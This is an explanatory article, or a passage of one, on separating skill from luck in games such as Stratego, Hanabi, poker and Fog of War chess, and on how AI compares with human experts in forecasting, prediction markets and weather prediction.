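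There is much less match evidence for Scrabble. Robbins classes it as a game with both chance and hidden information, since players draw letters at random and keep them secret. The program Maven beat the champion Adam Logan 9–5 in 1998, and Quackle beat the former world champion David Boys 3–2 in 2006. Against an equally skilled opponent, a player would do at least as well as Maven about one time in five, and at least as well as Quackle half the time. These matches therefore don't prove that computers are better than people at Scrabble, though they probably are, since they can memorize the dictionary and find every legal word.

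Dou dizhu, one of the most popular card games in China, pits one player with extra cards against a team of two. A side wins when one of its players is the first to get rid of all their cards. Sokota and colleagues built a dou dizhu program with the same general design as Ataraxos and tested it against other programs on 10,000 duplicated deals, with each program playing both roles.

| Opponent | Average score of the Ataraxos program | Standard error |
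|---|---|---|
| The same program without search | 0.107 | 0.012 |
| PerfectDou, the previous best program | 0.199 | 0.015 |
| DouZero, an older program | 0.350 | 0.016 |

The lead over PerfectDou is 13 standard errors, so there is no doubt about which program is better. But the standard error implies that the result of one duplicated deal has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the better program is ahead only about 55% of the time after one duplicated deal and about 91% of the time after 100. Without duplication, it would need more deals to reach the same certainty.

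The program's search also helps less against PerfectDou than against the program's own network. Search adds 0.047 to a score of 0.152 against PerfectDou, compared with a gain of 0.107 against the network. The search assumes that the other players use that network, so it would be expected to work best when they do. None of these matches included people, so they don't show how large the program's edge over a human expert would be.

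### A card game without an opponent

In Hanabi, two to five players work together for a shared score, with no opponent. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own, and the team has a limited number of hints for telling each other what they hold. The players try to play cards of five colors in the right order, and a perfect score is 25.

Sokota and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each team size, with the program playing every seat.

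| Players | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.65 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 24.86 | 89.9% |
| 4 | 24.85 | 88.4% |
| 5 | 24.41 | 58.1% |

The best program therefore averages at least 97% of the available points but still misses a perfect score in 10 to 42% of games. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because certain shuffles make a perfect score of 25 impossible even if every player can see all the cards. Others are due to the limits on communication or to mistakes by the program, and the results don't show how many failures each of the three causes accounts for.

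An agent can thus come very close to the best average result and still regularly miss one exact outcome, which matters if only a perfect score counts as success. The five-player team loses an average of 0.59 points per game but misses the perfect score of 25 in more than four games out of ten.

In Hanabi, the percentage of perfect games rose as more of the players used search, with the largest gains in the bigger teams. These programs therefore have not already reached a fixed limit set by the game's hidden information.

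### Language models in poker and Werewolf

All of the programs above specialize in one game. General-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, have also started to compete in games with hidden information. Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle run a public competition called Game Arena, which began with chess. In February 2026, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the competition was adding poker and Werewolf.

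In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the secret werewolves among them through conversation and votes, while the werewolves try to mislead them. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the January 22, 2026 leaderboard. Kelly reports that they could spot contradictions between what other players claimed and how they voted, and use those contradictions to win over their teammates. The same two models also led the leaderboard for chess, which has no hidden information.

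The eight highest-ranked models entered a knockout tournament in two-player no-limit hold'em poker, the game that Libratus and DeepStack played. A knockout is an unreliable way to find the best player at this game. With a standard deviation of 14 big blinds per hand, even a model with an edge as large as Libratus's would win a 1,000-hand match only 63% of the time, and three such matches in a row about one time in four. A leaderboard based on many more hands is better evidence of which model is best.

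Both rankings compare language models only with each other, so the top model in either could still be much weaker than a professional poker player or an experienced Werewolf player.

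## Studies that separate skill from luck

Based on its rating, Stockfish would score about 99.7% against the best human chess player. Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer at Stratego, and Libratus had at most a 66% chance of finishing a day's play ahead of a poker professional. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the three games by luck, because the matches differed in many other ways.

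### Why margins from different games are hard to compare

Human champions are probably closer to perfect play in some games than in others, because some games have far more players. The programs also differ in age. Deep Blue scored only 58% when it beat Kasparov, so comparing first victories over champions would make chess look more dependent on luck than Stratego.

Draws lower a stronger player's score even though the weaker player never wins. *Ludometrics* uses a set of about 65,000 games between leading chess players, 44.1% of which were draws. A player who drew that often and won all the rest would score 78%. Obscuro scored higher than that even though it lost a fifth of its games.

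The amount of play in a "game" also varies. Libratus was only slightly favored to be ahead after one hand but very likely to be ahead after 100,000, so poker can look like almost pure luck in a short match and almost pure skill in a long one.

Many of the matches were short. Ataraxos and Obscuro each played twenty games against a champion, and their scores differ by 5 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so the difference is too small to show which game involves more luck.

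The human players also had different opportunities to adapt. Niemeijer had three weeks to study a fixed program, while Obscuro's opponent had one night. Libratus changed its own play overnight. KataGo's losses to a program trained against a fixed copy of it show that adapting to an opponent can matter more than chance in the game.

Experiments avoid some of these problems by keeping the players the same and varying the luck, or by keeping the game the same and changing one part of a program.

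### Replaying the same shuffle

A computer generates its dice rolls and shuffles from a number called a random seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) used this in *Seeding for Success* to measure how much chance decides the winner in 15 tabletop games. For each game, they drew 200 seeds and played 1,000 matches with each seed.

The players were copies of one program, which tries many partly random continuations and picks the move with the best results. Each copy had a twentieth of a second per decision, and its own random choices changed from game to game. If the shuffle had no effect on who won, the first player would win about equally often with every seed.

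Goodman and colleagues' most useful measure is the trimmed span, the range of the first player's win rates after dropping the most extreme 5% of seeds. Even a game without chance has a trimmed span of about 0.06, because 1,000 games are too few to measure a win rate exactly. The table gives their results for most of the two-player games. The last column, calculated from variances they report, gives the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between seeds.

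| Game | Trimmed span | Seeds with a detectable effect | Share of variance due to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and Boxes | 0.06 | 0% | 0% |
| Dominion | 0.27 | 56% | 2% |
| Can't Stop | 0.37 | 60% | 4% |
| Colt Express | 0.50 | 86% | 11% |
| Stratego | 0.63 | 94% | 10% |
| Sushi Go | 0.67 | 76% | 18% |
| Virus | 0.70 | 73% | 9% |
| Love Letter | 0.87 | 88% | 13% |
| Poker | 0.99 | 95% | 55% |

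Connect 4, another game without chance, also came out at 0.06. With three players, Puerto Rico had a trimmed span of 0.08, Seven Wonders 0.34, Catan 0.51 and Hearts 0.52.

In the card game Dominion, the shuffle had an easily detected but small effect. More than half of the shuffles favored one player by more than sampling error would explain, yet the shuffle accounted for only about 2% of the variance. In Love Letter, a few extreme shuffles widened the span to 0.87, but most of the uncertainty about the winner remained after the shuffle.

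Poker stands out partly because of the version tested. Each player started with only five big blinds, so a game often ended after one hand, and with some shuffles one player could not win at all. If the shuffle settled 55% of games, even a perfect player would win only about 73% of the time under the coin-flip formula. The professionals who faced DeepStack started each hand with 200 big blinds and played up to 3,000 hands, so skill could affect the results much more.

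Stratego has no dice or cards, so its high figure presumably arose because the seed determined the starting arrangement of the pieces, which human players choose for themselves. Diamant uses a shuffled deck, but its trimmed span was only 0.05. Both players face the same cards, so a bad draw hurts them equally.

Goodman and colleagues also fixed one source of chance at a time. In Catan, players collect resources from a random map according to dice rolls. Fixing only the map gave a trimmed span of 0.31, and fixing only the dice gave 0.11. The map matters more because a poor starting position lasts the whole game, while many dice rolls partly cancel out. In Colt Express, a game about train robbers, the characters dealt at the start mattered far more than the order of the train carriages. The number of random events in a game is therefore a poor measure of its luck, since one early event can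 outweigh dozens of later ones.

### Better players make the shuffle matter more

Goodman and colleagues repeated the test for several games with players of different strengths. The weakest moved at random, and the others had between 2 and 250 milliseconds per decision. In almost every game, the seed had a larger effect when the players were better. Hearts was the main exception, and the researchers do not know why.

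A player who moves at random is likely to waste a good hand. Strong players use good cards well, so when two of them play each other, the one who gets the good cards usually wins. In Catan, the map and dice had no measurable effect on games between random players but a large effect once the program could play properly.

Both players in these games were equally strong, so differences in skill could not determine who won. The result therefore does not mean that skill matters less as players improve. Goodman and colleagues expect chance to narrow the gap between unequal players, but they did not test this. A weak player would probably waste some of their good luck, so a favorable shuffle may help them less against a strong player than it would help one strong player against another.

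More thinking sometimes led to worse results with a particular shuffle. For about one seed in six in Dominion and poker, the first player's win rate at a middle level of thinking time was significantly higher or lower than at both neighboring levels. Sampling error alone would produce this for about one seed in fifty.

Goodman and colleagues suggest how this could happen in poker. A program with little time may overestimate a medium-strength hand, bet too much on it, and win because the opponent happens to have weak cards. A program with more time makes a better decision on average over all the cards the opponent could have, but wins less in this deal. A single good or bad result is therefore weak evidence of how good the decision was.

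### Splitting up the variance

Cloud and Laber offer a more general method. Let Y be the result of a game and A the outcomes of all its dice and shuffles. Then

V(Y) = V[E(Y | A)] + E[V(Y | A)],

where V is variance and E is an average. To picture the first term, imagine playing the same shuffled deck many times and averaging the results, then doing the same for every other deck. The first term is how much these averages differ from deck to deck. The second is how much results still vary when the deck stays the same. The last column of the table of tabletop games is the first term divided by the total.

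Cloud and Laber's test case is SkillRPS, a game in which winning at Rock-Paper-Scissors adds a bonus to a player's skill number. If each skill number is a random whole number from 1 to 10, and a coin flip decides half of the games in some versions, their formulas divide the variance into three parts.

| Rock-Paper-Scissors bonus | Games decided by a coin | Skill | Chance events | Players' own moves |
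|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | None | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| 10 | None | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| None | Half | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| 10 | Half | 3% | 53% | 44% |

With a bonus of 10 and no coin, the game has no chance events, but skill accounts for only a tenth of the variance. The rest comes from the players' simultaneous random choices. Hidden information can create the same kind of luck in Stratego or Fog of War chess.

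The split between skill and chance also depends on how they are defined. In the fourth row, the coin decides half of the games, yet chance accounts for 76% of the variance. This is because Cloud and Laber count both whether the coin is used and how it lands as chance, and because squaring the differences makes the remaining effect of skill look smaller.

They also applied the method to about 150,000 poker hands from DeepStack's tests, including 45,000 against professionals. They trained a neural network to predict each player's average profit from the cards alone. For most players, the cards explained between 0 and 2% of the variance in profit per hand.

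Cloud and Laber's figure is lower than the one from the AIVAT analysis of the same match, in which the cards and DeepStack's random choices together accounted for about 98% of the variance. The two can differ because AIVAT values each card in light of the betting so far. A card that completes a strong hand is worth much more in a large pot than in a small one. If the same deck came up many times, the players would often fold early and only occasionally build a large pot, so the average profit for that deck would not be extreme. Cloud and Laber's figure leaves out this interaction between cards and betting. It would also be too low if their network failed to learn some of the ways cards combine.

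Even 1% of the variance can be large compared with skill. For a typical professional who finished 3,000 hands, the cards shifted expected profit with a standard deviation of about two big blinds per hand, while DeepStack's average edge was only half a big blind. Cloud and Laber therefore warn against using the chance share to measure how much luck a game involves. The share measures how much the deck favors one player on average, and a game can score close to zero and still have very unpredictable results.

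### What more thinking time is worth

A match between two versions of the same program avoids the problem of comparing fields of human players. Zhang and Sandholm ran eight such matches in Fog of War chess, each with 10,000 games. In every match, one copy of Obscuro had twice as much time per move as the other.

| Seconds per move | Score with more time | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 against 1/16 | 56.4% | 45 |
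| 1/4 against 1/8 | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/2 against 1/4 | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 against 1/2 | 54.0% | 28 |
| 2 against 1 | 53.7% | 26 |
| 4 against 2 | 52.3% | 16 |
| 8 against 4 | 52.4% | 17 |
| 16 against 8 | 52.3% | 16 |

Each score has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The benefit of each doubling in thinking clearly falls, but the last three results are too close to tell apart. Together, the eight doublings add about 240 Elo points, roughly Obscuro's lead over the top-ranked human, for 256 times as much thinking.

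Ordinary chess programs also gain less from each further doubling, so the falling gains don't necessarily mean that hidden information limits what calculation can achieve. Zhang and Sandholm describe their results as in line with those for regular chess but give no figures for regular chess. Without those figures, the comparison is too rough to show whether the gains fall faster in Fog of War chess.

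Draws explain only a little of the decline. They rose from about 9% of games in the fastest match to 16% in the slowest, but without them, the share of wins for the copy with more thinking time still falls from 57.0% to 52.7%. The program's design may matter more, because Obscuro evaluates the positions at the end of its calculations as if both players could see the whole board, and extra time does not correct that mistake.

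Better methods helped more than extra time. Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best Fog of War program, which Zhang and Sandholm had built a few years earlier. That is a 303-point Elo advantage, more than the gain from all eight doublings of time combined. At least against other programs, better play under the same hidden information could still gain a lot in 2021.

Three of their test matches also provide a check on whether luck compresses the ratings. Obscuro scored 81.9% against a version of itself that evaluated positions much more crudely, and that version scored 55.0% against the older program. The two rating gaps add up to 297 points, which predicts that Obscuro would score 84.7% against the older program, close to the actual 85.1%.

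The test gives no sign that randomness narrows the rating gaps between these programs much. If chance alone decided many games, Obscuro's actual score should have fallen short of the prediction. The test can't rule out a small amount of luck, because the uncertainty is about 20 Elo points and two of the three programs share most of their code.

### What better guesses are worth

When Sokota and colleagues gave Ataraxos cruder guesses about the hidden pieces, its rating fell by 70 points. Assuming the two measurements are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 30 points, so a drop this large would be unlikely if the cruder guesses had no effect. The difference can be significant even though the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

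Without any search, Ataraxos had a rating of 2,095. Searching with the poorer guesses about hidden arrangements added 53 points, and using the learned guesses added another 70. More than half of the gain from searching came from better guesses about which arrangements were likely. Some of a strong program's edge in Stratego therefore exists only because the game has hidden information to infer.

Extra computing time helped too. Ataraxos was rated 2,169 with about a quarter of a second per move and 2,218 with 1.26 seconds. This is a gain of about 21 points per doubling of time, close to Obscuro's gains at around one second per move. But the uncertainty in the Stratego result is almost as large as the gain, and the programs ran on very different hardware.

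These tests use programs as opponents, and people make different mistakes. The learned guesses could help less against a person whose setups are unlike anything in Ataraxos's training, because those setups might be harder to guess. They would help more against a person who gives away more information than Ataraxos does.

### The spread of human ratings

Another way to compare games is by how much their players differ in strength. Duersch and colleagues calculated the Elo ratings that best fit each game's results and compared how widely the ratings spread. A wide spread means that some players reliably beat others, which nobody could do in a game of pure luck.

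The researchers compared each game with 50%-chess, in which a coin flip decides half of the games. According to Heidelberg University, poker and the German card game skat fall below this benchmark, so the researchers classify them as depending mainly on luck. The card game Mau-Mau falls far below poker, and Go ranks above chess.

The method's results depend on the players as well as the game. In a separate study of online poker, Lambrecht, one of the three researchers, found that ratings were closer together in faster formats and at higher stakes. Faster formats may leave less room for skill, but higher stakes don't change the rules, so a better explanation for their effect is that they attract players closer in skill. He also found that ratings were more spread out in Omaha, a variant with more private cards, than in Texas hold'em.

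*Ludometrics* compares the spread of skill with how much each player's performance varies from game to game. Its luck measure is

luck = variance of performance / (variance of performance + variance of skill).

A value of 1 means all players are equally good, and 0 means performances never vary. The last column below converts the estimates into the chance that a player one standard deviation better than average outperforms an average player in one game.

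| Players or teams | Luck measure | Chance that the better side performs better |
|---|---|---|
| Go professionals | 0.586 | 72% |
| Leading chess players | 0.640 | 70% |
| NBA basketball, 2016 season | 0.764 | 65% |
| Major League Baseball, 2016 season | 0.901 | 59% |
| Race for the Galaxy, a card game | 0.998 | 51% |

Chess ranks as luckier than Go, as Duersch and colleagues also found. This is because the chess players in the sample were closer together in skill, relative to how much their performances varied, than the Go professionals were. The figure for Race for the Galaxy includes only players who had played 150 to 250 games by the time of the match, so it doesn't show how often they would beat a beginner.

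If a study looks only at the best players, almost any game will seem to depend on luck. *Ludometrics* cites Mauboussin, who wrote *The Success Equation* (2012) and calls this effect the "paradox of skill". Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues (2024), in *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking*, had this problem with chess. They tried to predict elite players' results at a leading tournament from their ratings and their results there the year before, but none of these factors was statistically significant. The sample was tiny, and all but one or two of the players were strong.

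Banerjee and colleagues used larger samples to measure how much players' win rates depended on experience and earlier results. Chess ranked highest for skill, and Teen Patti, an Indian card betting game, ranked lowest. Rummy and the dice game Ludo were in between. The data for the three lower-ranked games came from a gaming company, and the legal status of such games can depend on whether they count as games of skill. The ranking depends on how much weight the researchers give to learning compared with initial ability.

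### Whether poker players keep winning

Cloud and Laber cite two arguments that poker is not pure luck, one from a study of the World Series of Poker and one from a study of online play. Both are based on the strong link between how good players appear to be and what they later earn. If poker were pure luck, a player's past winnings would not predict future ones.

How strong the link should be depends on the number of hands. Suppose that the players' true average winnings per hand have a standard deviation of g, and that single hands have a standard deviation of s. The expected correlation between a player's average results in two separate periods of n hands each is

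r = g² / (g² + s²/n).

If s is 14 big blinds and g is 0.05, an edge a professional would consider sizable, the correlation is 0.02 for periods of 1,500 hands, 0.11 for 10,000 and 0.56 for 100,000. Skill and luck contribute equally after about 78,000 hands.

A mixed group of beginners and regulars would differ far more. If g were 0.35 big blinds, skill and luck would contribute equally after only 1,600 hands. Studies of the same game can therefore differ on how quickly skill shows up, depending on who was playing. Studies of persistence must also account for players who quit after losing, because the remaining players are not a random sample of those who started.

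### What a narrow spread does not show

Headroom is the gap between the best human play and the best possible play. This gap can be large even when human ratings are close together, because ratings only measure people against each other.

In 2017, Libratus beat four leading poker specialists by a margin almost three times what professionals regard as sizable, though the edge took thousands of hands to become visible. A substantial advantage over the best humans was therefore possible, even though human results put poker on the luck side of the 50%-chess benchmark. A perfect player might have won more, so the match gives a lower bound on the room for improvement over the best humans at the time.

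Ratings can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. As long as all good players avoided oversized bets, the habit put none of them at a disadvantage to the others, and their results stayed close together. A program that learned by playing against itself did not pick up the habit, and it profited from opponents who had little practice against such bets.

Backgammon also needs long matches to separate players by skill, but top humans lose only about 0.15 points per game to a perfect player, if current programs' estimates are right. The amount of luck in the two games does not explain why people had come closer to perfect play in one than in the other. A wide spread in skill among players also doesn't show that the best are far from perfect. Young children differ greatly at tic-tac-toe, and the best of them may already play it perfectly.

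## How far AI is ahead in forecasting, markets and weather

In a game, researchers can replay the same shuffle many times or use a program to estimate how much each mistake hurt a player's expected result. A particular election, share-price move or storm happens only once, and nobody knows all the facts that will decide it. Researchers can still score forecasts of such events, so they can compare AI systems with skilled people and older methods.

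### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

*Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. The first forecasts a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and the second forecasts 50% every day. Both are well calibrated, because each percentage matches how often it rains on the days given that forecast. But the first forecaster, who can tell the days apart, has a Brier score of 0, and the second has 0.25.

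If chance really affects an event, even a perfect forecaster can't average 0. When the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If an event has true probability p, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. Better forecasting can remove only the first term. When the true probability is 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average and someone who says 60% scores 0.22. With a gap this small, the better forecaster's lead reaches two standard errors only after about 340 such questions.

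### AI systems against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

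"Indistinguishable" is a weak claim because the human sample is small and old. In *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of ForecastBench's public data, Dominus (2026) notes that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares forecasters on market questions by subtracting the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's. By this measure the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035) and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040), so the intervals overlap almost completely. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a two-year-old human result. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and plans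 a new human round for autumn 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, ran a fairer comparison in early 2026, in which both sides forecast the same 99 questions at the same time. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. The bots lost by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025 they had lost by 20 points. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so a true gap of 1.25 points would reach two standard errors only after roughly 840 questions.

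Nine of the ten professionals still individually scored higher than every bot. The bots did better as a team partly because averaging cancels some of their errors. The best single bot lost to the professional team by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots lost by about 2 points.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, but gives neither the winning margin nor the number of questions. With so many entrants, the winner was probably lucky as well as skilled, so three places in the top five are better evidence of AI skill than the win alone. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best.

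These results put AI roughly level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. None of them shows a lead like the one Stockfish has over humans in chess.

Much of what AI adds to forecasting comes from fast, broad research. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that an AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster thinks that AI generally has worse judgment than people, but that thorough research makes judgment less important. Developers can also test a bot repeatedly on past events by giving it only the information available at the time, which doesn't work with people because they can't forget what happened.

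The evidence on which methods help forecasting bots is weak. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, while the others used 1.0. But in *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of bot makers, the correlation between number of sources and score was 0.19, which could easily be due to chance.

### How much of the error could anyone remove?

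The superforecasters' raw Brier score on the 57 market questions was 0.083. A forecaster who knew each event's true probability would average the same score if those probabilities were all about 9% or 91%. The superforecasters could also have scored 0.083 if every outcome was already settled and they lacked the facts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty that some uncertainty is irreducible but that people observe only one timeline.

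Researchers often split the Brier score into parts, one of which, called "uncertainty", is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the average chance. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) uses 123 events, of which 23 happened, so a forecaster who gave each event a 19% chance would score 0.152. Anyone who can tell likely events from unlikely ones scores better, so "uncertainty" is not the irreducible part of the score.

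If forecasts improve over time, some of the earlier error was avoidable. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the score of leading language models on ForecastBench improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year (lower is better). Poor calibration is also a sign of avoidable error, since a forecaster can correct it without learning anything new about the events.

Simulated worlds offer a more direct test. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on a game of Freeciv, a civilization-building strategy game, and asked them to predict later events. The average Brier score of nine models worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so at least some of the error at 210 turns was avoidable. The models were also overconfident. In a related analysis, a civilization's treasury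 ended up below a model's 10th-percentile forecast in about half of the long-range cases. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the same kind of simulated games, argues that more capable models can forecast worse when a shock such as a war breaks a trend.

Lee and colleagues propose restarting the same saved game many times with different random seeds. If a city falls in 70 of 100 runs, the best forecast is about 70%, and a Brier score of about 0.21 is the lowest anyone could expect from the information in the saved game. They have not yet scored forecasts this way.

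For real events, the irreducible uncertainty can only be estimated. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. Even with data on the users, the content and how the same content had spread before, their best model explained less than half of the variance. In a simulated network, perfect knowledge allowed much better predictions, but a small error in judging a post's appeal lowered the limit substantially. They concluded that the real limit was probably not far above their model's accuracy, though this depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter.

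### Why an edge in a market shrinks

To profit from a forecast, a trader has to know something that the price doesn't already reflect. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs 60 cents, and an AI correctly estimates the probability at 70%. Each contract then earns an average of 10 cents. But buying pushes the price up, and if other traders have similar systems, they will buy too. Once the price reaches 69 cents, the same forecast earns an average of only 1 cent per contract, before fees.

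In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Mantic says customers already use its forecasts for trading. A founder of Preseen expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little profit for ordinary bettors.

ForecastBench is the best-documented evidence on whether AI systems forecast better than the market, although it involves no trading and the analysis has not been peer-reviewed. Most entrants could see a market price from ten days before their forecasts were due. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each passes the test without the correction, and Dominus argues that it is fair to test them this way because other people had singled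 them out before the analysis. The test is slightly too strict because it compares forecasts with the price on the due date, which is more accurate than the older price in the question. Still, ForecastBench's own baseline models would have done better by copying the price they saw.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint, reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose models and finds no improvement over two years. Dominus also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI matched but did not beat the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions.

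Reports of large trading profits come from founders and journalists, not audited accounts. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another company, FutureSearch, gained 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and September. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a founder claims to be beating the stock market by 25%.

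Turning $35 into $1.94 million means multiplying it by about 55,000. A bettor with no edge has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of ever doing this at fair prices, whatever the strategy. Millions of people use prediction markets, so a few could get there by luck if enough of them repeatedly risked most of their money. Few people bet like that, so the developer probably had an edge. But the result became news because it was extreme, and it doesn't show how large the edge was. The money also can't keep growing at that rate, because larger bets move the price more.

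Ordinary investment records are even harder to judge. If a fund beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year with a standard deviation of 20, the square-root formula gives it a 60% chance of being ahead after one year, and its lead takes 64 years to reach two standard errors. A system that makes hundreds of small bets a year can demonstrate an advantage sooner, if the bets don't all depend on the same events.

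If AI traders have an edge, it probably comes mostly from speed and volume, since they can follow thousands of markets and react to news within minutes. Some also have better data. Mantic, for example, gives its system paywalled specialist datasets.

### Why weather forecasts fail after about two weeks

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which always contains errors because instruments are imprecise and don't cover every place. The errors grow because slightly different winds carry air to slightly different places, where it meets different conditions. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days.

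If errors doubled steadily every five days, halving the initial error would always gain another five days, so forecasts would have no fixed limit. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described how errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger features. Each further halving of the initial error therefore gains less time. For example, if the first halving gained 5 days, the second 2.5, and each later one half as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed 10 days, however precise the measurements.

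This is what people usually mean by the "butterfly effect" in debates about predictability. The classical claim is that it prevents skillful forecasts of the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. It does not rule out predicting averages, such as a warmer season. More recent studies put the limit somewhat later. According to one cited by Vonich and Hakim, cutting today's initial errors to a tenth of their size would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

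### What machine-learning weather models have shown

Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations for air, heat and water. AI models learn how the atmosphere usually changes over 6 to 24 hours by training on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. They forecast further ahead by predicting one such interval after another. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues write in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that AI models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. AI models still do poorly on extremes unlike anything in their training data.

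AI models also don't reproduce the butterfly effect. When researchers make tiny changes to the starting state, physics-based forecasts diverge rapidly within a day or two, but AI forecasts diverge slowly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same weakness in four recent models.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this weakness has the same cause as the models' accuracy. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so a model learns their average effect on the large-scale weather without the errors they would introduce. The researchers compared versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps made forecasts that stayed useful for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew quickly, more like they do in the real atmosphere, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0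 days.

Vonich and Hakim used another AI model, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state to bring the forecast closer to the weather that actually followed. This cut errors after ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of cases with longer adjustments, forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days, and some skill remained until day 33.

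The fit is impressive because the adjusted starting values amount to only about 1.6% of the numbers in the weather sequence being fitted. But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since finding the starting state required knowing the weather that followed. The adjustments may also have compensated for flaws in GraphCast instead of correcting measurement errors. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting states into Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21%, on day four.

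*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a follow-up, supports this explanation. Vonich and Hakim first adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state, again in hindsight, and got a similar improvement. They then adjusted both, keeping a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. With those starting states, the gap between the two models' gains fell from 64% to 10%. Some of that agreement is built into the method, and both models learned from the same reconstructed weather, so they may share some errors.

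The two-week limit therefore still stands for real forecasts, although its exact length is uncertain. A model that lacks the butterfly effect is also a poor tool for testing how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. AI models outperform physics-based ones mainly because they have learned from decades of data to better infer how large-scale weather develops. Their measurements are no better, since both usually start from the same kind of estimate of the atmosphere. AI models can also run many forecasts quickly, but running more of them doesn't show which one is right.

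### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A perfect forecast of a hurricane's path lets people evacuate but doesn't change the path. Trading on a market forecast does change the market, but usually to the trader's disadvantage, because buying raises the price.

To bring about an outcome, an agent must know what its actions would cause, which ordinary forecasting questions don't test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking whether the economy will be weak if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes because a weak economy helped them win, even if their policies don't harm it. The article reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?" than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters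 on such questions.

Researchers can use Freeciv to test knowledge of causes directly. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, gave one civilization 500 extra gold or a different government, and let the game continue. They could then score forecasts of the change's effects, which is impossible for a real election. They describe these trials as demonstrations, and the opponents in their games follow fixed rules, so success there might not carry over to people who notice and respond to attempts to influence them.

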